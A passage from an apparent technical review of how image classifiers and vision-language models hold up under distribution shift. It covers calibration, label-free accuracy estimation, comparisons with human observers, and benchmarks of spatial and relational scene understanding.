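Mania and Sra's assumptions can also fail in other ways. They guess that CLIP rises above the line because the images it gets right differ from those earlier classifiers get right, which would violate the ordering assumption. Shortcuts can instead break the assumed limit on how much groups of images change in size. In the cow and camel example, the shape classifier is right and the background classifier wrong on 4.5% of benchmark images, so the two are about as well ordered as real ImageNet models. On the evenly mixed test, that group grows tenfold, to 45%. As expected, *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that in real data the relationship stayed curved on probit axes for datasets with such misleading cues and became straight for datasets without them.

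### Models that tie on the standard test

A line fitted to models whose accuracies differ by tens of points is little help in choosing between two models with the same accuracy. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere. A sound model may then score just as well as a faulty one, and which of them training produces depends on chance. An unavoidable shortcut is a separate problem. If the best possible benchmark score required using the background, every well-trained model should share that fault.

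D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network first trained on 300 million images, varying only the final stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets. The corruptions are at their strongest level.

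| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

If their accuracies are normally distributed, 95% of the ResNet-50 copies fall within a range of about half a percentage point on ImageNet but more than nine points on pixelated images. D'Amour and colleagues found no clear correlation between a copy's accuracy on ImageNet and its accuracy on any of the corruptions, so ImageNet accuracy could not have been used to pick the copies that handle corrupted images better.

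The evidence from new photographs is weaker. Average accuracy on ObjectNet hardly varied between copies, so choosing one at random would have lost little accuracy. But the copies made different mistakes. Two ResNet-50s gave different answers on 51% of ObjectNet images, compared with 25% of ImageNet images from the same classes.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested ten models that detect eye disease from retinal photographs and were identical except for their random starting values. The models' accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the standard test. Two of the models had similarly reliable confidence on the four familiar camera types but clearly different reliability on the new one. Only 287 images came from the new type, but the researchers found that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation in accuracy.

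### Confidence under shift

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right on 80% of the images where it is 80% confident. The invented example below has 1,000 photographs from each of two sites.

| Confidence | Old site: photographs | Old site: right | New site: photographs | New site: right |
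|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 540 (90%) | 500 | 375 (75%) |
| 60% | 400 | 240 (60%) | 500 | 225 (45%) |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 780 (78%) | 1,000 | 600 (60%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated at the old site, but at the new one it is overconfident by 15 points at both levels. The expected calibration error averages these gaps, weighted by the number of photographs, so it rises from 0 to 15 points. Average confidence falls only from 78% to 75% while accuracy falls by 18 points, so someone monitoring only confidence would miss most of the drop.

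Developers often correct a model's confidence with temperature scaling, which divides its raw scores by a constant chosen on labelled images and leaves its answers unchanged. The constant may not work when conditions change. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), uncorrected ImageNet models had calibration errors above 55 points on the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. A correction designed for covariate shift often reduced these errors to below 15 points.

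Newer models are better calibrated on changed images. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers built on large pretrained models were substantially better calibrated under shift than those trained from scratch, and that correcting their confidence afterwards still helped. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that recent models had lower calibration error on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, while older models had higher error. However, a low calibration error on shifted images doesn't prove that a model's confidence responded to the shift. A model that is right 85% of the time but only 75% confident becomes better calibrated if its accuracy falls to 75% and its confidence stays the same.

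Calibration also varies between tasks. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports the calibration error of an image-text model, used without further training, on ten image datasets. The error averaged 4.4 points, but was 1.6 on a collection of common objects and 9.1 on satellite images.

### Objects of no known class

Out-of-distribution detection tries to identify images of objects that belong to none of a supervised classifier's classes, so that a system can reject them. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that the term is ambiguous, because some researchers also apply it to familiar classes in a new style or setting. The two cases call for different responses. A classifier with a dog class should still label a drawing of a dog "dog", but it should reject a photograph of an animal it has no class for.

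A simple detector of unknown objects rejects any image on which the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of images from known classes, then measure the false positive rate, which is the share of unknown objects it also accepts. If it accepts 300 of 1,000, the rate is 30%.

In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built a hard test from ImageNet's mistakes. From the validation images in which ReImageNet's annotators had found no ImageNet object, they kept 655 that they could assign to a definite class outside ImageNet's list. The best supervised detectors had a false positive rate 3.8 times as high on this set as on NINCO, another recent test.

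ImageNet's search engines and voters had already matched these objects to a known class by mistake, so most of them probably look a lot like that class. The training images probably contain similar mistakes, which would have taught classifiers to accept such objects. The set is therefore a demanding test of fine distinctions, but it doesn't show well how often detectors miss unknown objects in ordinary use.

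### Estimating accuracy without labels

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled images under every kind of shift. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new images can be determined only if assumptions about the shift are strong enough to determine the correct labels of those images too.

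Suppose a classifier recognises 90% of dogs and 60% of wolves, and the old test has equal numbers of each. It answers "dog" for 65% of the images, and its accuracy is 75%. At a new site it answers "dog" for 80% of the images. Under label shift, this means 80% of the animals there are dogs, and accuracy is 84%. Under covariate shift, each answer is as reliable as before (69% for "dog" and 86% for "wolf"), and accuracy is 72.5%. The classifier's answers are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether accuracy went up or down.

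Practical methods rely on patterns that have held in past experiments. Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence, starts with labelled images from the old setting. If the model got 78% of them right, the method finds the confidence level that 78% of them exceed. It then estimates accuracy in the new setting as the share of new images above that level. The table compares its average error, in percentage points, with the errors of two simpler estimates, the model's average confidence and how often two copies trained with different random seeds agree.

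| Shift | Average confidence | Agreement of two copies | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, corrupted images | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar kinds | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Non-living things, new kinds | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the rows for new kinds, the broad classes stay the same but their members change, as if a model had learned "dog" from some breeds and was then tested on others. Thresholded confidence was still the best of the three methods, but its errors of 11 and 18 points are too large for most decisions about whether to use a system.

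Baek and colleagues measured agreement, or how often pairs of different networks gave the same answer, on both old and new images. When the networks' accuracies fell on a line, their agreement rates did too, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement needs no labels, so a researcher can use the agreement line in place of the accuracy line. For ImageNetV2, the agreement line predicts that a model with 76% accuracy on ImageNet will score 66.0%, while the line fitted with labels predicts 64.0%.

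A refined version of the method had an average error of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on satellite images, similar to thresholded confidence (1.1 and 1.5). On tumour images from a new hospital, its error was 5.5 points, compared with 11.9 for thresholded confidence. On images from new wildlife cameras, its error was 5.0 points, compared with 12.1 for thresholded confidence, but average confidence did slightly better, at 4.5.

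The method also gives some warning of when it won't work. In the tumour and wildlife data, accuracies did not follow a clear line, and neither did agreement rates, which a user can check without labels. But this check can't detect every failure. If the correct labels change while the images stay the same, the networks' answers don't change, so their agreement doesn't either.

Researchers still only partly understand why agreement works. Some earlier theory required calibrated models, but *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that agreement ranked models' accuracy well even where the models were no longer calibrated, with rank correlations of 0.93 on ImageNet-R and 0.98 on RxRx1, a dataset of cell images. Estimates can still rank models well but get their accuracy levels wrong. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that the earlier studies did not establish when separately trained models will agree.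 According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most work on estimating performance still makes strong assumptions about the source of a change, although in practice the population can change at the same time as the data become faulty.

### Cautious estimates

A method for estimating accuracy can have a small average error and still overestimate most of the time. Rosenfeld and Garg tested several such methods on 11 image datasets. For models trained in the usual ways, thresholded confidence was off by 6.7 points on average, but it overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases. The overestimates grew as true accuracy fell, which is when a warning is most needed.

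Their alternative is a bound that concerns only the model in use. They train a second, simple classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on old images and disagree with it on new ones. Then

new error ≤ old error + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on old images) + sampling allowance.

If the old error is 10% and the critic disagrees with the model on 2% of old images and 30% of new ones, the new error is at most 38% plus the allowance. The bound assumes that the gap in disagreement between old and new images is no larger for the true labels than for the critic. This is plausible, because the critic is chosen to make the gap as large as possible and nobody chose the true labels to make the model fail.

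The bound held in 98.9% of cases, but it was 15 points from the true error on average. It held in only 75% of cases for models trained to represent old and new images similarly, because that training also makes it harder for a critic to find disagreement. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) found that the formula used to train the critic can miss some of the possible disagreement, which makes the bound look tighter than it should and may make it false.

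Labelling even a small sample avoids most of these assumptions. If someone correctly labels 400 randomly chosen photographs from the new site, the model's accuracy on them will be within five percentage points of its true accuracy there, at 95% confidence, whatever kind of shift has occurred.

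## Comparing models with people

A model may do worse on a new set of photographs because the photographs are harder. Testing people on both sets helps to check this. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 70% while people's stays at 95%, the new photographs still contain enough information to name the objects, and the model is failing to use it. If people's accuracy also falls by 20 points, much of the model's drop probably comes from photographs that are blurred, ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

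Human accuracy also depends on who takes the test. The 5.1% error rate that a model first beat in 2015 came from one annotator, who practised on 500 images before labelling 1,500. Russakovsky and colleagues also tested a second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and got 12.0% of 258 images wrong. The winning model of 2014 was more accurate than the second annotator but less accurate than the first.

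### Trained people on ImageNet and ImageNetV2

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year building a better human baseline. Three of them marked every answer that 72 models had given on 40,683 images as right or wrong, so that an image could have several correct labels. Five people, all co-authors, then trained on other ImageNet images. They practised the groups they found hardest, such as terriers and monkeys, and wrote a 400-page guide to the classes. Over 28 days, each of them labelled a shuffled mix of 1,000 images from ImageNet and 1,000 from ImageNetV2.

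| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes (also trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

No person's accuracy changed by more than a point, while the models lost between five and eight. Person A made more mistakes than AdvProp and FixRes on ImageNet but fewer than either on ImageNetV2.

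The five people's average error rose from 4.8% to 5.4%, whereas FixRes's error more than doubled, from 4.5% to 10.4%. This difference in proportion suggests that people's smaller drop in accuracy isn't just a result of having little room to get worse when they are right 97% of the time. Memory of the test images probably doesn't explain it either. Persons A, B and C had seen the images while preparing the answers and then avoided them for six months, but D and E had never seen them and held up equally well. All five also reviewed the final answer key, which may have raised the human scores somewhat on both sets.

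This result is compatible with Engstrom and colleagues' finding that ImageNetV2's pictures are slightly harder, despite appearing to conflict with it. That finding relied on quick votes by untrained workers. People who know the classes and can take their time seem able to overcome the extra difficulty, so a better model should be able to as well.

People made most of their mistakes on animals, especially dog breeds. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects, the best person scored above 99% on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, while the best network scored 95% and 89%. Two years later, Vasudevan and colleagues compared newer models with the same person on the ImageNet images. Two of the models scored higher than the person over all classes, but the person, at 99.0%, was still slightly better on objects. ImageNet has therefore shown no overall human advantage since 2022, and researchers looking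 for one have to change the images.

### Distorted images at a glance

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) was the largest such comparison of its time. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people completed 85,120 trials with 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes, and noisy or rotated pictures. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain. The person then chose one of 16 broad categories, such as "chair" or "dog". The team gave the same images to 52 models.

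Averaged over all 17 sets, the best models were more accurate than people. They were ahead on 12 sets, including those with noise, low contrast and false colours. People were still ahead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images and pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The amount of training data made the biggest difference. Ordinary network designs trained on 14 million to 940 million images came much closer to people than the same kind of network trained on ImageNet alone. Adversarial training did not help, and networks trained more strongly to resist attacks lost more accuracy when images were randomly distorted.

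Geirhos and colleagues kept the viewing time short because a standard image classifier processes a picture in a single pass, and they wanted people to do something similar. They note that people might do better with a longer look. The best models of 2021 had therefore caught up with people who saw distorted images only briefly, which is a weaker achievement than catching up with people who can study them. Shankar and colleagues, by contrast, gave their five people a task that they could work on for weeks.

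In 2023, David Mayo and colleagues measured the difficulty of images by flashing them for different lengths of time and recording how long people needed to recognise the object. The benchmarks they examined were weighted towards images that people recognise at a glance, so a model's average score can rise even if it makes no progress on the harder images. Suppose people recognise 900 of 1,000 test images at a glance and need several seconds for the other 100. A model that gets 90% of the quick images and 40% of the slow ones right scores 85%. If it improves to 96% on the quick images but doesn't improve on the slow ones, its score rises to 90.4%.

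### Error consistency

A model can be as accurate as people and still miss quite different images. To measure this, Geirhos and colleagues count how often two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong about an image. Some agreement happens by chance. If the observers have accuracies p and q and make their mistakes independently, the expected agreement is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

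Error consistency, written κ, is the share of the remaining possible agreement that the observers achieve:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

For two observers who are each right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04, or 68%. If they actually agree on 84% of images, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Here are four ways in which their answers could overlap on 100 images:

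| | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never miss the same image | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | −0.25 |
| Independent mistakes | 64 | 32 | 4 | 68% | 0 |
| Partly shared mistakes | 72 | 16 | 12 | 84% | 0.5 |
| Identical mistakes | 80 | 0 | 20 | 100% | 1 |

Correcting for chance matters most when accuracy is high, because two observers who are each right on 95% of images will agree on 90% of them even if they never miss the same one.

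In the counts that Russakovsky and colleagues published, their less practised annotator and the 2014 contest winner were both right on 219 of 258 images and both wrong on 7, so they agreed on 87.6%. With accuracies of 88.0% and 94.2%, they would agree on 83.6% by chance, so κ is about 0.25. This figure is rough because between them they misclassified only 39 images.

In the 2021 experiments, people tended to get the same images wrong as other people. Models also tended to share errors with other models, even when their designs and training methods differed. Agreement between people and models was clearly lower. On the five sets where people were more accurate, better models also made more human-like mistakes, but this trend did not appear on the other 12 sets. On sketches, CLIP and a few other models trained on very large datasets agreed more with people than with standard networks. Noisy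 Student was far more accurate than people overall but had low error consistency with them.

Part of the gap on those 12 sets may be due to arithmetic. If a model is right on 95% of images and a person on 80%, exactly one of them must be right on at least 15%. Expected agreement is 77%, so κ can't exceed 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, even if the person also misses every image the model misses. As a model becomes more accurate than people, its highest possible κ with them therefore falls. κ also doesn't reflect which wrong answers were given. If a person mistakes a cat for a dog and a model mistakes it for an airplane, that counts as agreement.

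Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models resemble each other because they learn the same shortcuts from the same data. To test this, they trained one copy of a network on ordinary ImageNet photographs and another on versions altered to look like paintings. The result supports their explanation, since the two copies shared fewer mistakes than two very different networks trained on the same photographs.

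### Recognising an object by its overall shape

In 2021, people still beat models on silhouettes, among other images, and a larger study in the journal *iScience* found the same weakness in models in September 2026. Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University made altered versions of 240 images from 48 everyday categories, according to Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026). Some were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a texture, such as fur, with no recognisable outline. Still others filled the frame with many small objects, which kept the internal details but destroyed the usual outline.

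The team compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. None reproduced the human pattern of results across all the conditions, and the networks were consistently less accurate than people when only the silhouette was left. With a sample this large, the weakness is unlikely to be specific to one design. However, the gap between people and the best network is more informative than the number of networks that were less accurate than people. The team also did not test every general-purpose assistant now in use.

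*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* supports the same conclusion. When an outline conflicted with the texture inside it, people named the shape correctly in 87% of trials, while five leading networks did so in 35%. However, only the people were told which cue to use.

Neural networks can do better on some tests of shape. At a vision science conference in May 2026, bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa presented networks that matched human accuracy in experiments on three-dimensional perception, which they describe as a first (*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, 2026). These networks had learned from sequences of views and information about the viewer's movement. Working out an object's three-dimensional structure is a different task from naming a silhouette, so the results don't contradict each other.

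### Robust classifiers and human categories

Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to changes that people can't see. In 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested whether it also makes the classifier's categories more like people's, using pictures designed to get different labels from two robust classifiers. A search program adjusted the input to an image generator until one classifier gave high confidence to one label, such as "lion", and the other to a different label, such as "race car". The team made 1,008 such pictures using four classifiers. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture.

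Each classifier gave the same answer as a person 49% to 51% of the time on the pictures designed around that classifier. The majority answer of the other nine people matched that person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the classifiers matched their answer no more often than chance.

The average of 50% follows from the design, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and each human answer must match exactly one of them. The experiment could have found a winner among the four classifiers, but it did not. If one of them had drawn its boundaries where people do, it would have matched their answers about 86% of the time, and the other three would have averaged well under 50%.

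A more useful estimate of the gap comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people detectably more often. The 14-point gap would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs, because the team had selected pictures on which robust classifiers disagree.

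### Are human-like errors the right standard?

The choice of images can determine whether people or models appear more capable. In 2016, Shimon Ullman and colleagues cropped or blurred pictures step by step until most people could no longer name the object. They called the drop in accuracy at the last step the recognition gap. If 90% of people recognise the smallest usable crop and 20% recognise the next one, the gap is 0.7. The gap averaged 0.71 for people but only 0.14 for machine vision programs, and the team concluded that human vision uses features that the programs lacked. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (2020) reports that when a network's failures determined the crops instead, the network had a fairly large gap and people had a small one. The procedure stops where the chosen observer begins to fail, so it tends to give that observer the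 larger gap.

The comparison is similarly uneven for the pictures used by Reznik and colleagues. A program can search for images that expose one classifier's peculiarities, but such a search is very hard to run on one person, so nobody knows whether individual people have comparable weaknesses.

Human categories are also not purely visual. In *Visual Categorization*, Wang (2026) discusses evidence that monkeys can generalise many distinctions, such as animate versus inanimate, but fail on culturally defined ones. In this respect, they behave more like networks trained only on images than like people. Some disagreements between people and models may therefore reflect missing cultural knowledge rather than poor vision. Other disagreements are harder to explain this way. In an example from Google DeepMind (2025), people choose the starfish as the odd one out of a fox, a starfish and a cat, but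 a vision model chose the cat. The company found systematic differences of this kind in many vision models.

Whether a model should make human-like mistakes depends on what it is for. A scientist who uses a network as a model of the brain needs it to fail where people fail. Human-like mistakes can also make a system easier to supervise, because its users have some idea of which images will be difficult. But imitating people can conflict with being accurate. In Turing-like tests, judges try to tell a model's answers from a person's, so they can identify a model when it is right where most people would be wrong. A study of such tests in *Nature Human Behaviour* in October 2026 found that the gap between models and people is narrowing.

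Shared mistakes are a disadvantage when a model checks a person's work. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right 80% of the time about whether a scan shows a tumour, and a colleague reviews every scan on which they disagree. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on 4 scans in 100, and nobody reviews those. If κ is 0.5, both are wrong on 12. The more human-like model halves the number of scans to review, from 32 to 16, but lets through three times as many errors.

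## Asking about relations, counts and space in a scene

Most comparisons between models and people test whether they can name one object. A model can do well at this without detecting how the objects in a picture relate to each other. Researchers test scene understanding separately by keeping the objects the same and changing only their relation, number or position.

### Same words in a different order

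Tristan Thrush and colleagues (2022) built *Winoground* from 400 such cases. Each has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". An image-text model scores how well each caption fits each photograph. Here is an invented example:

| | Photograph of plants around a bulb | Photograph of a bulb around plants |
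|---|---|---|
| "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The text score gives credit if the right caption scores higher than the wrong one for both photographs. The model in the example passes, because 0.31 is higher than 0.30 and 0.34 is higher than 0.33. The image score gives credit if the right photograph scores higher than the wrong one for both captions. The model fails this test, because the first caption scores 0.33 with the wrong photograph and only 0.31 with the right one. The group score requires success on both, so the model fails that too.

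Chance is well below 50% because several comparisons must all be correct. With random scores, two independent comparisons are both correct a quarter of the time, so chance is 25% for the text and image scores. For the group score, the two correct combinations must have the two highest of the four scores. Only one of the six possible pairs is right, so chance is 16.7%.

People scored 89.5% on the text measure, 88.5% on the image measure and 85.5% on the group measure. A CLIP model scored 30.8%, 10.5% and 8.0%, which is worse than chance on two of the three. A model that ignored word order completely would give both captions the same score for any photograph. It could not pick one caption over the other, and it would pick the same photograph for both captions, so it would score zero on all three measures. A model that recognises the bulb and the plants but makes little use of word order would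 therefore be expected to score below chance.

In *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) asked models to choose between captions such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The team traced this to CLIP's contrastive training, because a list of the objects is usually enough to match an image to its caption. Models still matched images and captions fairly well after the researchers shuffled the words. Adding reordered captions to the training data as wrong answers raised accuracy on relations to about 80%.

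Winoground also tests other abilities. Anuj Diwan and colleagues (2022) sorted its 400 cases and found that fewer than half were free of complications such as tiny details, odd phrasing or a need for outside knowledge. Its strict scoring also misses some of what models can do. Yinglun Zhu and colleagues (2025) instead asked which way of pairing the captions with the photographs has the higher total score. In the example above, the right pairing wins by 0.65 to 0.63, although the model fails the group score. Using this rule with GPT-4.1, they reported the first result above the estimated human level on Winoground. The rule depends on knowing that each caption belongs to exactly one of the photographs, which isn't known for an ordinary picture, and it raises the score expected from guessing to 50%.

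### Different pictures that CLIP encodes alike

Many vision-language models use CLIP or a similar network to turn an image into numbers, which a language model processes. If two different pictures produce almost the same numbers, the language model has little basis for giving different answers. Shengbang Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched for such pairs by comparing CLIP with DINOv2, a network trained on images without captions. They kept pairs whose similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP but below 0.6 in DINOv2. A typical pair differs in which way an animal faces or whether an object is present.

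For each of 150 pairs of pictures, the team wrote a question about the difference between the two and gave credit only if a model answered correctly for both, so random guessing would score 25%. People scored 95.7%, and GPT-4V, OpenAI's leading vision-language model at the time, scored 38.7%. Because the team chose pairs that CLIP failed to separate, these scores don't show how often such confusions occur in ordinary pictures. The diagnosis is also incomplete, because the similarity score compares one summary of each image, whereas many vision-language models also receive separate information about each patch, which may preserve the difference.

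### Geometry and altered objects

*Vision Language Models Are Blind*, by Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues (2024), used simple drawings instead of natural scenes. Models had to say whether two circles overlap, how many times two lines cross, or which letter in a word has a ring around it. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 58% on tasks that people should get entirely right, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers moved the shapes well apart, so the models understood the questions and could see the shapes. They had trouble with exact positions when shapes touched or nearly touched.

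When an object is familiar, a model can also go wrong by answering from what it knows about the object instead of what the picture shows. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, An Vo and colleagues (2025) edited pictures of familiar things, such as giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Five models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered correctly on the unaltered subjects but averaged only about 17% on the altered ones. Most wrong answers gave the usual number. Removing the background, which helps to identify the subject, raised accuracy by about 21 points, and it should have made much less difference if the models simply couldn't count.

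*Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (Lin, Su and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to whole scenes. Its benchmark, ContraSense, contains generated pictures of things like a black banana, a burning ice cube or a cat towering over a city. Each picture comes with six multiple-choice questions about the objects, their colours, number and relation, and what is strange about them. The main score counts a picture only if a model answers all six correctly.

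| Model | Ordinary pictures | ContraSense |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 86.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 92.0% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4o | 85.4% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 85.4% | 52.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.7% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision (11B) | 81.7% | 37.6% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 79.2% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 81.0% | 35.9% |
| People | not reported | 96.0% |

Under the all-or-nothing rule, these figures are lower than the accuracy on a single question. If errors were independent, GPT-4.1's 60% would correspond to about 92% per question. But the errors are not spread evenly. On a hand-picked set of questions about details that break expectations, GPT-4.1 got 45% right, where chance is 20%.

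The drop from ordinary pictures overstates the effect of expectation, because one of the six questions differed between the two sets and models could usually answer the ordinary version of that question without seeing the picture. GPT-4.1 also wrote the captions and questions, which may have helped it. It chose option C about twice as often as option E, so some mistakes had nothing to do with the pictures. The paper dates from November 2026, but all eight models are from 2025 or earlier, so the results don't show how current models would do.

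### Working out what a scene implies

Current models have been scored on *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, a test that Guo, Gu and colleagues released in October 2026. Its 522 questions, on 288 photographs and 234 video clips, are about things that people can infer from a scene but that it doesn't show outright, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why a man stops running after a bus. Models answer in their own words, and another model, Claude Opus 5, checks each answer against points that people wrote in advance. Judges from two other companies agreed with its verdicts more than 95% of the time.

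GPT-6 Astra had the best score of any model in the paper, 53.6%, while 20 people averaged 93.1%. By late October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Scale Labs' ranking with 55.4%. Each score has a margin of error of about four points, so the two models are effectively tied.

Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives some of the questions. One shows a long shelf of law journals and asks whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all answered on each of three attempts that there was too little space. Another asks which way the wind is blowing a striped flag. It is blowing towards the camera, but all three models said from right to left. Different models repeated the same mistakes, so the errors are probably not random.

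The size of the gap between models and people depends partly on how the team chose the questions. Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and reviewers kept only the 15% that passed three rounds of checks, dropping any on which people could not agree. This makes the answer key more reliable but removes the questions on which people would have scored worst. The effect on social questions, the weakest area for most models, is hard to judge. Guo and colleagues caution that scores on questions about people's intentions measure agreement with the annotators, whose answers may not be true of the people in the picture.

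### From photographs to a floor plan

Models have done better on another spatial test. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model receives about 20 interior photographs of a flat and draws its floor plan. It does this for 50 flats in turn and can keep notes on what it learns. A score of 0 corresponds to random plans and 1 to perfect ones. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 0.586 in late October 2026, the same as the human score. GPT-5.5, one of the leaders when the test came out in May, scored 0.362.

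Half of the score before this rescaling comes from the doorways. The program counts the connections between rooms that appear in both the drawn plan and the true plan, then divides by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose the true plan has a hall that opens onto a kitchen, a bedroom, a bathroom and a living room. A drawn plan with only three of these doorways and a false one between the bedroom and bathroom shares three connections out of five, which gives 0.6. The rest of the score depends on features such as the number of rooms and how many doors each has.

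This test measures a useful part of spatial understanding but leaves out others. The scoring program accepts rotated and mirrored plans, so a model can confuse left and right throughout a flat without losing marks. Distances between rooms have little effect on the score. The model's tie with people is uncertain because people drew plans for only 12 of the 50 flats. People might score higher than the model across all 50 if those 12 were harder than average, or lower if they were easier.

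Both rankings date from October 2026, before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Getting a simple question right every time

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of questions that most people find easy. It has 544 prompts in 136 families of four. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 79 of the families use images. Faisal (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that the prompts within a family differ in wording, objects or layout.

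The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. The stricter main score counts a family only if a model gets all four variants right on all four attempts. The five averaged 85.8% on this score, and GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. If errors were spread at random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all 16 answers right in 61% of families (0.97¹⁶). The actual scores are much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a few families. A user who encounters one of those families would see the model fail repeatedly.

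The scores cover text questions as well as pictures, but 73% of all wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Rojas reports that 31% of wrong answers misjudged a position, direction or path, and 23% miscounted objects. So models still make the counting and position errors they made in 2024, although much less often on easy questions. The test probably overstates how often these errors occur in ordinary use, because its original questions were mildly screened for failures. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once in four attempts.

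### Seeing, reasoning or expectation

Several different faults can lead a model to answer that a five-legged dog has four legs. The image component may lose the information about the extra leg. The language model may receive that information but fail to use it, or it may rely on what it learned about dogs in general.

One way to locate the fault is to train a simple classifier on the image component's output. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues did this with their drawings and found that the output contained enough information to solve the tasks, so the language models were failing to extract it. *Pixels, Patterns, but No Poetry* (2025) reached the opposite conclusion using other pictures that people read easily, because retraining a model's image component quickly improved its results and retraining the language component did not.

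These findings are compatible, because an image component may record whether two circles touch but lose a different kind of pattern. Retraining also may not show where a fault was. If retraining the image component fixes a problem, that component can supply what was missing, but the original fault might have been in its connection to the other component. *HueManity* (2025) has a similar limit. People and a retrained ResNet-50 read characters in dot patterns much better than nine leading vision-language models did. This shows that the pictures contain enough information, but the ResNet-50 had the advantage of training on the task.

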